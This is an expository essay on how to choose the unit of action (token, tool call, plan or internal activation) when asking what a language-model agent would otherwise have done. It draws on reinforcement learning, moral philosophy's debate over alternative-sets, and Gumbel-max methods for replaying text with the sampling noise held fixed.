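# Which unit counts as an alternative action for a language-model agent

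## What must be fixed before asking what an agent would otherwise have done

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly running a language model and acting on the text it produces. Such agents write software, search the web and handle customer requests. When an agent does damage, or does well, people ask what would have happened if it had acted differently. For a chess program, the alternatives are understood to be the other legal moves. A language model, however, produces text in small fragments, and nothing in the model marks where one action stops and the next begins. Anyone asking the question must therefore choose how long a stretch of behaviour to replace, and that choice can change the answer.

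### One short run

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. An agent adds a second loop around this one, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software outside the model, called the "harness", assembles a prompt and samples the model. If the output requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and samples again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request.

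OpenAI's documentation for its gpt-oss models gives an example of a function call. The prompt contains general instructions, a question about the weather in San Francisco, and the definitions of three functions, which return the user's location, the weather in a given place, and the weather in a list of places. The model first emits the reasoning message "Need to use function get_current_weather." It then emits a second message, whose header names `get_current_weather` as the recipient and whose body is the string `{"location":"San Francisco"}`. This message ends with a special token that stops the sampling. So far nothing outside the model has changed. The harness then parses the string, runs the function and appends the result, `{"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}`, as a new message. The model runs again on the whole text, including its earlier reasoning, and writes the next message, presumably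 the answer.

Even a run this small comes apart in at least six ways.

| Unit | In the weather run | A possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The fragment after "San" | "Diego" for "Francisco" |
| Sentence | The five words of reasoning | A sentence proposing to find the user's location first |
| Message | The second message, header and body | A reply to the user with no lookup at all |
| Tool call | The function and argument that the harness parses | `get_location`, which needs no argument |
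| Plan | Look up the weather, then report it | Ask which day the user means, then look it up |
| Activation | The numbers inside the network just before "Francisco" | Numbers recorded while the model read about another city |

These rows sometimes overlap. Codex has a built-in tool for updating its plan, so a change of plan in Codex can itself be a tool call. A replacement may also count as a different action in one row and the same action in another. For example, if the model had called the third function with a list containing only San Francisco, the tokens and the tool call would have been different, but the user would have learned the same thing.

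### States, actions and policies

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own behaviour. A Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and rewards. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. For a language-model agent, the policy is the trained model together with its sampling settings. A trajectory is the record of one complete run.

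None of this fixes how large an action is. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) writes the probability of a tool-using agent's run in two ways:

$$P(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi(y_k\mid h_k)$$

Here $P(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory $\tau$ for a given task, $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ is the number of turns and $K$ is the number of tokens the model emitted. In the first product, $a_t$ is the model's complete output at turn $t$, and $s_t$ is the state before it: the task, all earlier outputs and all the environment's replies so far. In the second product, $y_k$ is the $k$-th token, and $h_k$ is the task, the earlier tokens and the replies received before it. Both products leave out the probabilities of the environment's replies. They are equal because the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities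 of its tokens, so we cannot use the trajectory's probability to determine the true unit of action.

In a board game, the rules define what counts as one action. AlphaZero, the game-playing program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), has a policy over a fixed list of 4,672 chess moves: 64 squares from which to pick up a piece, times 73 ways of moving it. The program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. A chess move could be split into two choices, first the piece and then its destination, and the paper describes moves this way. But under the rules of chess the two choices make one move, and the opponent replies only after both.

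Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that the actions of these agents are "often implicit in the strings they output". The closest thing to a built-in list of actions is the vocabulary, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives as the default action space. Researchers who train agents often depart from that default in different ways. *SeeUPO* (2026) presents both a token-level formulation, where each token is an action, and a sequence-level one, where the action is a complete response. In *Agent Lightning* (2025), an action is the entire output of a single call to the model, so the five words of reasoning and the weather request would together be one action. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) counts only the operation addressed to the environment, not the reasoning.

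These are training conventions, and a convention may train a model well without correctly describing what the agent could have done instead. *CAPO* (2026) justifies its choice on the grounds that the environment advances once per complete action and never in the middle of one. That is true of the weather run, but it only establishes when the world changed, and someone may care more about when the outcome became settled.

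The choice of unit matters more in longer runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for determining which parts of a run contributed to its reward, cites one software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. Such a run has a few dozen places where it could have gone differently if each turn counts as an action, but it may have many thousands if each token does.

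### The tree of possible futures

Philosophers and logicians picture this as a branching tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Branching Time* describes a tree of moments and histories, where a history is one complete way things could go. Histories can coincide for a while and then divide.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, apply much the same picture to language models, treating a text as one path among those the model could have taken. They generated a base text, substituted each sufficiently probable alternative at each token, and had the model complete the text many times from there. Asked for the British head of state, a model may end with Queen Elizabeth if it writes "The current year is 2021" and with King Charles if it writes 2024 instead. In one trivia question, the sampled answers favoured the correct actress,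 Robin Tunney, until token 34, where they shifted abruptly to Mia Sara, the wrong answer. Some of the forks occurred at punctuation marks. Comparing only whole answers would not have shown where these paths diverged.

The shape of the tree depends on the unit. A tree of tokens branches at "Francisco", while a tree of tool calls branches only at the finished request. Even after choosing the unit, we must make three more choices to define an alternative branch.

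One thing to fix is the reference action, which replaces the actual unit. It may be a fresh sample from the same policy in the same state (resampling), a correction written by a person, or a no-op, the "do nothing" baseline used in impact measures. A reference is on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Bigelow and colleagues give the story opening "Billy woke up in a...", where "hotel" and "spaceship" are both plausible next words. An experimenter can also force in "coconut", and the model will continue from it, but the resulting story is little evidence of where the model was likely to go.

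The analyst must also fix the continuation, which is the assumption about how the agent behaves after the branch point. Suppose a call to `get_location` replaces the weather request. If the model continues under its own policy, it may well ask for the weather next, and the user gets the same answer one step later. If the analyst instead assumes an optimal agent from there on, a weak model's early mistakes look harmless whenever an optimal agent could repair them without loss, even if the weak model would not.

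The last thing to fix is whether the alternative branch draws new random events or keeps those of the actual run wherever they still apply.

### The contrast between the actual unit and its replacement

Zhang's survey puts all four choices into one expression:

$$\Delta_u=\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim q_u,\;\rho}\big[\,R(a)-R(a')\;\big|\;z_u\,\big]$$

The unit $u$ may be a token, a segment, a turn, a tool call, a memory operation or a message between agents. The agent actually produced $a$ at that unit. The replacement $a'$ comes from $q_u$, the declared distribution of reference actions, which may put all its weight on a single alternative. $R(a)$ is the score of the run's outcome with $a$, and $R(a')$ is the score with $a'$ in its place. Both branches must start from $z_u$, the effective state just before the unit. $\rho$ specifies everything downstream: the continuation policy, how far ahead to look,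 the scoring method and the handling of random events. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over whatever is not fixed. $\Delta_u$ is therefore the expected difference in outcome between the actual unit and the declared reference, from the same prior state.

An invented example shows how much $\Delta_u$ depends on $q_u$. Let $R$ be 1 if the user receives the right temperature and 0 otherwise, and suppose the actual weather request always succeeds. If the reference is a fresh sample from the model, and one sample in ten names the wrong city with no later recovery, then $\Delta_u = 1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. If the reference is always the wrong city, $\Delta_u = 1$. If it is `get_location` and the model then goes on to request the weather, $\Delta_u = 0$. All three values are correct for the same tool call. Zhang therefore objects to reporting only a number called "credit", the usual word for the share of an outcome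 assigned to one unit.

Matching the prior state means restoring the exact state of the decoder and the sampler, along with any files and databases the agent has altered. Feeding the transcript back into the model does not do this. Zhang constructs an example in which even the sign of an effect cannot be recovered from text logs. Suppose a hidden coin determines which of two commands the agent issues, and every run succeeds. Command A could have worked in all the runs, while command B would have failed in exactly those where the agent issued A. Then A is better by one half on average. The roles of A and B could also be reversed, making A worse by one half, and the logs would be identical. If an experimenter can restore the full state and run both commands from it, the average difference between the paired runs is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta_u$.

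### Intervention and counterfactual

An average of this kind is interventional, since it summarizes the distribution of outcomes that follows when the unit is set to a given value. A strict counterfactual is about how a single run that has already happened would have gone if the unit had been different and the random draws had stayed the same.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example in which patients either recover or die, and half die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. An experiment that assigns treatments and counts survivors cannot distinguish the two, because each raises the recovery rate from 50% to 80%.

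A patient who died under treatment 1 would also have died untreated. A patient who died under treatment 2 had an even chance of surviving untreated, because that treatment kills patients regardless of whether they would have recovered. The probability that a patient dies of the treatment and would otherwise have survived is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ for treatment 2. The averages are the same because treatment 2 also saves more of the patients who would have died untreated, 0.4 of all patients compared with 0.3.

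Survival counts alone are not enough to calculate the 0.1. The calculation also needs a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and a noise term. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes three steps: infer the noise from what actually happened, replace the action, and predict the outcome through the same mechanism. The accuracy of the answer depends on how accurate the assumed mechanism is.

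An agent's run has two sources of noise, the sampler and the environment. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) holds the sampler's noise fixed while changing the model. Noise from the environment, such as whether a page loaded or what another user did in the meantime, is usually much harder to reproduce.

$\Delta_u$ remains an average difference, not a strict counterfactual, even when the two branches share random events. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so as long as sharing leaves each branch's distribution of outcomes unchanged, it affects only how noisy the estimate of $\Delta_u$ is. Sharing can, however, change the number of individual runs that the replacement would have turned from failure to success or from success to failure. The average may be enough for improving a policy, but determining whether a particular tool call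 cost a particular customer money requires the strict counterfactual.

### Candidate answers

One possible unit for an agent's alternative actions is the sampled token. The model assigns probabilities directly to tokens, and nobody has to interpret the output to identify them.

Another answer is that an action is whatever output the environment reads. On this view, the finished weather request was an action and the five words before it were preparation, because the harness ran only the request.

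Pona and colleagues prefer to define an action by the meaning of the output. In their example, an agent in a text game picks option 2, which is to hide from a bear. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Inference over tokens makes "2" more likely again, which turns a cautious agent into a reckless one. Their method carries over the caution instead, but it requires an expert or a second language model to define the categories of meaning.

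A fourth candidate is the plan. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) extended the notion of action in reinforcement learning to "options", courses of behaviour that last many steps, so that going to lunch can be an action just as a muscle twitch can.

The action might also be an internal decision, a pattern of activation that determines the choice before any text shows it. In an ordinary model, researchers have to search for this pattern. Other models are designed around an internal decision. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* covers designs in which the policy selects a compact internal code and another component turns the code into tokens. By June 2026, researchers had validated these designs only at moderate scale.

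The remaining answer is that the unit depends on the question. An engineer deciding which commands to block has reason to vary tool calls, while a researcher asking when an answer became settled has reason to vary tokens. But people may pick the unit after seeing which one gives the result they want. Zhang's proposed reporting card partly addresses this problem by requiring researchers to declare the unit and the reference action, and to show that their conclusion holds under other plausible choices of both.

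## Walking and talking: how the choice of alternatives changes a verdict

Moral philosophers ran into a similar difficulty in the 1960s with act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative to it has a better outcome. Applying this view requires a list of alternatives, and Lars Bergström (1966) and Hector-Neri Castañeda (1968) noticed that different lists can lead to contradictory verdicts.

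### One act in several versions

Most acts have more specific versions. A person can walk while talking or walk in silence, and the results may differ. Gustafsson (2024) uses this example in *Binary act consequentialism* to explain the problem of act versions. Suppose that walking and talking is worth 3, not walking 2, and walking silently 1, and that if this person walked, she would walk silently.

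If her alternatives are walking and not walking, then walking is worth 1, because she would do it silently. Not walking is worth 2, so she ought not to walk. If her alternatives are instead walking and talking, walking silently, and not walking, then not walking is wrong, because it is still worth 2 and walking and talking is worth 3. The person, the walk and its effects are the same in both calculations.

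Bergström held that a list of acts is suitable only if the agent cannot avoid doing at least one of them and cannot do more than one. A set that meets both conditions is an alternative-set. If the list contained only the two ways of walking, the person could avoid both by sitting down, and the outcome of sitting down is surely relevant to whether she should walk. If she can do two acts together, she doesn't have to choose between them.

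Castañeda's argument shows what happens without the second condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates it with a teacher who would do best to open the window and shut the door. Castañeda assumed that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. So opening the window and shutting the door must each have a better outcome than any of its alternatives. If the two acts are alternatives, each must be better than the other, which is impossible. Bergström replied that they are not alternatives, because the teacher can do both. His reply resolves this case but not the walking case, where both lists satisfy both conditions.

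### Maximalism and minimalism

Maximalists compare only maximally specific acts. An act is maximally specific if it already includes every voluntary act the agent could combine with it. On this view, the person in the example ought to walk and talk. She therefore ought to walk, since she can't do both without walking. Portmore's *Opting for the Best* likewise accepts that if kissing your partner passionately is your best option, you ought to kiss her, even if you would in fact do it without passion and the result would be disastrous.

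Minimalists instead compare each voluntary act with not doing it. Gustafsson defends this position, which he traces to Jeremy Bentham. On this view, the person has two obligations that she can't both meet. She ought not to walk, since 2 is more than 1, but she also ought to walk and talk, since that is worth 3 and anything else she might do is worth at most 2.

Bergström used Hamlet to make this objection. Hamlet can live and marry Ophelia (value 3), live and not marry her (value 1), or stop living (value 2). He will in fact live and not marry her. The minimalist test implies that he ought not to go on living, because 2 is more than 1, and that he ought to marry Ophelia, because 3 is more than 1. Erik Carlson later argued that a moral theory should be able to guide someone who knows all the relevant facts, and that incompatible instructions don't help that person decide.

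Gustafsson replies that one can avoid violating an obligation either by fulfilling it or by acting so that it no longer applies. If Hamlet lives and marries Ophelia, then living is worth 3, and he has no obligation to die. More generally, an agent who takes the best available course does nothing wrong by the minimalist test. If any act in that course were wrong, not doing it would have had a better outcome, so the course would not have been the best one. The drawback of this reply is that whether an act is obligatory depends partly on what else the agent does. Gustafsson accepts this and points out that most rival solutions have the same feature.

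He also gives a positive argument for minimalism. In the ordinary sense of "ought" and "wrong", an act ought to be done exactly when not doing it is wrong. But an alternative-set with three or more members cannot contain both an act and its omission, because the omission is compatible with the other members. Maximalists therefore need a separate, derivative account of why the omission is wrong. This favors minimalism as a unified moral theory, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know which of an agent's outputs led to a loss.

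Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) proposed letting the question determine the set of alternatives. To decide whether someone ought to do a particular act, they compare it with what she would do instead. To decide what she ought to do at a particular time, they compare all the maximally specific acts open to her. Gustafsson objects that Hamlet's death would then be both wrong and not wrong. But a blog post, *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), argues that the two sides disagree about little of substance. In Hamlet's case, both can agree that dying is better than what he would otherwise do, and that marrying Ophelia is better still. They disagree only about which comparison the English question "ought I to do this?" refers to.

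The contradiction goes away if each verdict specifies its set of alternatives. Gustafsson thinks that splitting "ought" like this makes it arbitrary which set goes with which sense. That is a fair objection to a theory of obligation, but an engineer comparing the outcomes of two tool calls doesn't need a single "ought" and can report both comparisons.

We can also do without a privileged set of alternatives. In *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism*, Nair counts one act as an alternative to another if the agent can do it but cannot do both together. Not walking is then an alternative both to walking and to walking and talking, but those two acts are not alternatives to each other. Suppose that, as G. E. Moore held, an act is obligatory only if it has a better outcome than every alternative. Then the person is obliged to walk and talk, but she is obliged neither to walk nor not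 to walk. This avoids the conflict, but it's strange that she could be obliged to walk and talk without being obliged to walk, and Nair regards this as a drawback.

### What an agent would do and what it could do

These examples depend on facts about how the agent would behave, namely that the walker would be silent and Hamlet would not marry. Actualists believe such facts help determine what someone ought to do, whereas possibilists believe only what the agent could do matters.

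The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, second best if he declined, and worst if he accepted and never wrote it. He is able to write it, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off. Actualists say he ought to decline, because accepting would lead to the worst outcome. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do.

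The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes serious objections to both views. If Procrastinate takes the possibilist's advice and accepts, the worst outcome will follow, and a friend who knew his habits would tell him to decline. Possibilists can answer that his unconditional obligation is to accept and write, and that he has only a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write.

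Actualism seems to let people escape obligations by having a bad character. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody on either day, but actualism implies that he ought to kill one today.

A case from Jacob Ross (2012), which Gustafsson discusses, shows how this can go wrong when an act is compared with its omission. A grandfather is about to give a child arsenic by mistake. He could instead give her water, or drain cleaner, which would injure her severely but not kill her. If he did not give her drain cleaner, he would give her arsenic, so minimalism combined with actualism implies that he ought to give her drain cleaner. Gustafsson replies that the grandfather can avoid doing anything wrong only by giving her water. He adds that maximalism has much the same problem when the choices come one after another, so the problem really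 comes from actualism. I think he is right about the theory, but the example also shows that almost any action will look good if the reference action is something terrible that the agent would otherwise have done.

The choice of alternative-set matters only under actualism. Gustafsson's argument for this is easier to follow with two formulas:

$$V_{\text{act}}(x)=v(m_x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{poss}}(x)=\max_{m\in M(x)}v(m)$$

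Here $M(x)$ is the set of all maximally specific versions of an act $x$, $v(m)$ is the value of the outcome of version $m$, and $m_x$ is the version the agent would carry out if she did $x$. An actualist values walking at 1, while a possibilist values it at 3 and so judges not walking to be wrong on both lists.

The alternatives to $x$ in an alternative-set together cover every way of not doing $x$. If each act is valued by its best version, the best alternative is therefore exactly as good as the best way of not doing $x$, however finely the set divides those ways. An actualist instead values a broadly described act by a single version, which may not be the best, so dividing the act into its versions can change the ranking.

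### What an agent can secure now

Portmore (2015), in *Maximalism and Rational Control*, argues that the story of Procrastinate leaves out a crucial detail, namely whether he would write the review if he firmly resolved today to do so. If he would, he ought to accept and make the resolution. If he would put the review off no matter what he resolved today, then accepting and writing is not one of his present options, and he ought to decline.

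Portmore claims that an act is an option for someone at a given time only if she has control over it at that time. The abstract of *What Are Our Options?* calls such acts "scrupulously securable". Roughly, an act is scrupulously securable if the agent would perform it given intentions and permissible attitudes that she is able to have now. Eating a healthy dinner is not scrupulously securable for a man who would do so only if he irrationally believed that his life depended on it.

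To show why present control matters, Portmore imagines a five-year-old, Saru, playing with a keyboard. Saru could save millions of lives by typing an email that explains how to cure cancer. He can press the first key, and after each correct key he would be able to press the next. But nothing he can do or intend now would lead him to type the whole email, so curing cancer is not one of his options.

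The agent's control also limits how specific a maximally specific option can be. Portmore can decide to punch a bag softly, but not to punch it with exactly 100.0002 newtons of force.

Critics of Portmore's approach say it still excuses people too easily, since someone with bad enough dispositions may be unable to secure the best course. But the approach makes clear that a list of alternatives must specify the time it applies to, because writing the review may not be an option for Procrastinate today but may become one when the book arrives.

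### Deleting with and without a backup

Suppose an agent has to free up disk space. It has a `delete` tool with a setting that determines whether a folder is backed up first. Deleting a folder with a backup is worth 3, leaving it alone is worth 2, and deleting it without a backup is worth 1. If the agent calls `delete`, it will not ask for a backup.

| Alternatives compared | How the call is completed | Values | Best alternative |
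|---|---|---|---|
| Delete; do not delete | As the agent would complete it | 1; 2 | Do not delete |
| Delete with backup; delete without backup; do not delete | As each alternative specifies | 3; 1; 2 | Delete with backup |
| Delete; do not delete | In the best possible way | 3; 2 | Delete |

The top two rows reproduce the disagreement about the walk. The bottom row is the possibilist's version of the top one. Actualism corresponds to letting the agent's own policy complete the call, and possibilism corresponds to assuming that an optimal policy completes it. Designers of penalties for side effects face the same choice.

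Which row is useful depends on who is choosing, because a safety filter and the agent have different alternatives for the same call. If the filter can only allow or block the call, it should block it, because otherwise the agent will delete the folder without a backup. If the filter can also change the setting, it should turn the backup on and let the call through.

The comparison also depends on the branch point. Suppose the backup requires a separate `copy` call. After deleting the folder, the agent can no longer copy it. Just before the deletion, it still can, but whether copying leads to the outcome worth 3 depends on what the agent does next.

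So far the example has assumed that there is a fact about how the agent would complete the call. Philosophers usually make the same assumption about people, mostly for ease of exposition. But a language model samples its output. If it requests a backup with probability $p$ after writing the function name `delete`, the expected value of deleting is:

$$3p+1(1-p)=1+2p$$

This is greater than 2 only if $p$ is greater than one half. With $p=0.1$, deleting is worth 1.2 on average, and the agent does better to leave the folder alone. A change to the sampling settings could raise $p$ above one half and reverse the verdict.

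Chance is also a problem for the reply that an obligation can lapse. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) considers a version of Procrastinate who is overwhelmingly likely, but not certain, to leave the review unwritten. Even if he accepts and then writes it, he was still unlikely to write it when he accepted, so his obligation to decline doesn't disappear. Likewise, even if the model happens to sample the setting that makes a backup, writing `delete` was worth only 1.2 when the model wrote it.

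The post's solution is that people have obligations to perform only individual acts, because reasons cannot guide someone to perform a whole sequence of acts. Applying this to the deletion requires deciding what counts as one act. If the completed tool call is one act, deleting with a backup is available and best, but if each token is an act, the model should not write `delete`.

### What is voluntary for a trained policy

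The analogy is weakest where the philosophers rely on the idea of a voluntary act. Gustafsson's definitions apply only to voluntary acts, and he points out that this restriction can determine whether maximalists and minimalists disagree at all. If Procrastinate controls only whether he accepts, then accepting and declining are his only voluntary acts at that moment, so both views compare the same two acts and agree. To apply either view to the deletion, we would need to know whether the model controls the backup setting when it writes the function name.

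A model isn't able to do something merely because it has some probability of producing it. If a sampler leaves every token with a positive probability, the model could in principle produce a cure for cancer one token at a time, but counting that as an option would be the same mistake as giving Saru the option of curing cancer. Many samplers exclude unlikely tokens, but it would be odd if the agent gained or lost abilities whenever someone adjusted that cutoff.

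Portmore's own criterion is rational control, which people exercise by recognizing reasons and responding to them. We could roughly test an agent for something similar by telling it in some runs that the folder contains the only copy of a company's accounts, and in others that another copy exists. If it requests a backup mainly when told there is no other copy, its behaviour is at least sensitive to the relevant reason.

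Keshet would not accept this as evidence of choice (*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, 2026). He argues that random variation in a model's output is not authorship, and that even a reasoning model that generates several candidates and selects one does not recognize reasons as reasons. In his view, such models have no commitments of their own and cannot be morally responsible.

Keshet bases part of his case on a description of training as next-token prediction on existing text, with sampling used only afterwards. This leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own sampled outputs. The omission weakens his inference from how models are trained, but it doesn't refute his claim about commitment. His conclusion is also about responsibility, whereas an experimenter can replace a tool call and measure the difference in outcomes whether or not the model chose that call. Assigning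 degrees of blame requires further assumptions.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of language-model agents. It describes agents whose files record beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary language. The surrounding program feeds these records to the model, so they affect what the agent does. In one simulated town, each character's program uses the day's important memories to plan the next day. A recorded plan to make a backup before deleting anything might therefore play the role of Procrastinate's resolution and make the better course securable.

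Whether it does so depends on how reliably the plan affects later calls. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, emphasize that the underlying model keeps no record of earlier exchanges unless the program puts them back into its prompt. Small changes in wording can also produce very different outputs. If the program shortens the history and drops the plan, the model may write the `delete` call with no record of the earlier decision to make a backup.

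## Tokens: replaying text generation with the sampling noise held fixed

The token is the natural first candidate for an agent's action because it is what a language model samples. A computer generates the random numbers behind each draw and can produce the same ones again, whereas a doctor can't reproduce the chance events that affected a patient. For tokens, we might therefore be able to answer the strict counterfactual question of how this particular text would have continued if a different token had been sampled.

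### Running the same text again

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue from there, it thanks the user for asking and gives no reason for liking purple. But it also leaves out the sea when it continues from the original "blue", because the sampler draws new random numbers, so the comparison can't show what difference the word made.

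What is missing is a rule for what the sampler does when the random numbers stay the same and the probabilities change. The Gumbel-max method supplies one. The model gives each token $m$ a score $\phi_m$, called its logit, and the token's probability is $e^{\phi_m}/Z$, where $Z=\sum_k e^{\phi_k}$. The sampler adds a separate random number $U_m$ to each logit and picks the token with the largest total:

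$$\text{next token}=\arg\max_m\,(\phi_m+U_m)$$

Each $U_m$ comes from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. To sample it, a computer draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates $-\log(-\log u)$.

To see that this rule reproduces the model's probabilities, suppose that token $m$ has the total $x$. The density of that event is $e^{\phi_m-x}\exp(-e^{\phi_m-x})$, and each other token $k$ has a smaller total with probability $\exp(-e^{\phi_k-x})$. Multiplying these together and integrating over $x$, with $v=e^{-x}$, gives the probability that $m$ wins:

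$$P(m)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{\phi_m-x}\exp(-Ze^{-x})\,dx=e^{\phi_m}\int_0^{\infty}e^{-Zv}\,dv=\frac{e^{\phi_m}}{Z}$$

A user would notice no difference from ordinary sampling, but all the randomness is now in the noise, and everything else is deterministic.

To replay a text, the program keeps the tokens before the branch point and inserts the replacement. At every later step, it computes new logits from the changed text and adds the noise from the same step of the original run. Storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every step would take a lot of memory, so Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator instead, which is a few integers per step. In their example, when the replacement is "purple", the replayed text describes purple as the colour of lavender.

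They also had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and loses its treasure. When they renamed her Maeve and kept the noise, the next sentence was identical, but then the plot changed, and Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship altered only the last few words of the story. Renaming the ship brought in a rival captain, who defeated her. A reader would not expect the plot to depend on the ship's name. Since the noise was the same, the new plot must come from the model's sensitivity to the name. The effect of the name grows as each changed token affects the ones after it.

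However, each noise draw is tied to a generation step rather than to a particular word or idea. If the replay takes one more token than the original to say the same thing, every later draw is applied to a different word. The replay can therefore diverge from the original for reasons that have little to do with the replacement.

Even so, replays stay closer to the original than fresh samples do. Chatzi and colleagues took answers to 2,000 user prompts and regenerated each one twice, once after changing a random token in the first half and once after changing one in the second half. Across the resulting 4,000 texts, replays differed from the original by fewer edits than fresh samples did, for both models tested.

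A replay can also reveal an effect that comparing group medians would miss. The same researchers had Llama write census records for fictional people, which gave them 114 usable records, and then replayed each record with the person's sex changed. Most of the men had the same or a lower income when changed to women, and most of the women had the same or a higher income when changed to men. Yet the men and women in the original records had identical median incomes.

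### Inferring the noise afterwards

Most transcripts don't include the random numbers used to generate them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* describes how to draw noise values that would have produced the observed text. At each step, the token that appears in the text must have had the largest total of logit plus noise. The procedure first draws this winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log Z$. It then draws a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit and cut off at the winning total. Subtracting the logits from the totals gives the noise values. Because many sets of noise values could have produced the same text, repeating the procedure gives a range of possible replays, whereas recorded noise gives exactly one.

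Once the noise is known, an experimenter can replay the text with a different prompt, or with the same prompt and a different model. The paper changes the model, editing the weights of GPT2-XL, an older model, so that it places the Louvre in Rome. The original model had written 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris. In the replays, 54.6% mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Some replays changed more than the city. For example, a museum founded by Bernard le Gendre in 1308 became one founded by Pope Hadrian in 1108. Fresh samples from the edited model would have shown what it tends to write, but not how the edit changed each original sentence.

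### Counterfactual stability

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the sampler draws A. A change to the prompt then raises A's probability to 0.7 and lowers B's to 0.3. A fresh sample would be B 30% of the time, but a Gumbel-max replay is certain to be A. Because A was drawn the first time, its noise minus B's must be greater than $\log(0.4/0.6)\approx-0.41$. For A to be drawn again, that difference only has to be greater than $\log(0.3/0.7)\approx-0.85$.

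If the sampler had drawn B instead, the replay would be B with probability $0.3/0.4=0.75$ and A otherwise. Averaged over both cases, the replay is A with probability $0.6+0.4\times0.25=0.7$, as it should be.

This is an instance of counterfactual stability, which Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, define for any number of outcomes. Let $p$ be the original probabilities and $p'$ the new ones. If the original outcome was $i$, the replay can give a different outcome $j$ only if

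$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j}>\frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

An outcome changes only to an alternative that has become more likely relative to it. This seems sensible, since it would be odd to say the model would have written a different word because the word it actually wrote had become relatively more likely. The guarantee can fail if the sampler first discards unlikely tokens, as many do, but in tests by Chatzi and colleagues, replays with such samplers still stayed closer to the original than fresh samples did.

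### Why the data do not single out this noise model

Other samplers produce the same probabilities but different replays. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. A different action changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The sampler lays the outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a point on the line, and returns the outcome at that point. If it returned outcome 2, the point lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the new probabilities, the same point falls on outcome 3 if the outcomes are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but on outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3.

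Both orders give the right probabilities before and after the change, so no amount of sampling could distinguish them. Stability rules out outcome 3 because outcome 3 became less likely while outcome 2 did not. This is a reason to prefer one noise model, but it isn't evidence that the model is the true one.

There is also a more formal argument for Gumbel noise. Suppose we choose among more than two options by adding independent noise from the same distribution to each logit and picking the option with the largest total. The choices will match the model's probabilities only if the noise is Gumbel. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed this account of choice in 1927, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation* justifies using it mainly by precedent.

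Stability is not always desirable, either. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, imagine a treatment with three possible results, "bad", "better" and "best". Their probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without the treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. An untreated patient had the "better" result. Stability allows that the treatment would have given this patient the "bad" result, because "better" became less likely while "bad" stayed the same. A doctor who knows that the treatment never hurts anyone would reject that answer. Haugh and Singal also show that Gumbel-max is not the only stable model. Lorberbom and Maddison (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, propose a family of alternatives from which to choose the one that gives the least noisy estimates.

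Haugh and Singal avoid choosing a noise model by reporting the range of answers across all possible noise models. In the two-token example, the chance that A would have become B could be anywhere from 0 to one half. Over ten such independent steps, the chance that the text stays the same could be anywhere from 1 in 1,024 to 1. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also objects that ranges computed without further assumptions are often very wide and get worse over many steps.

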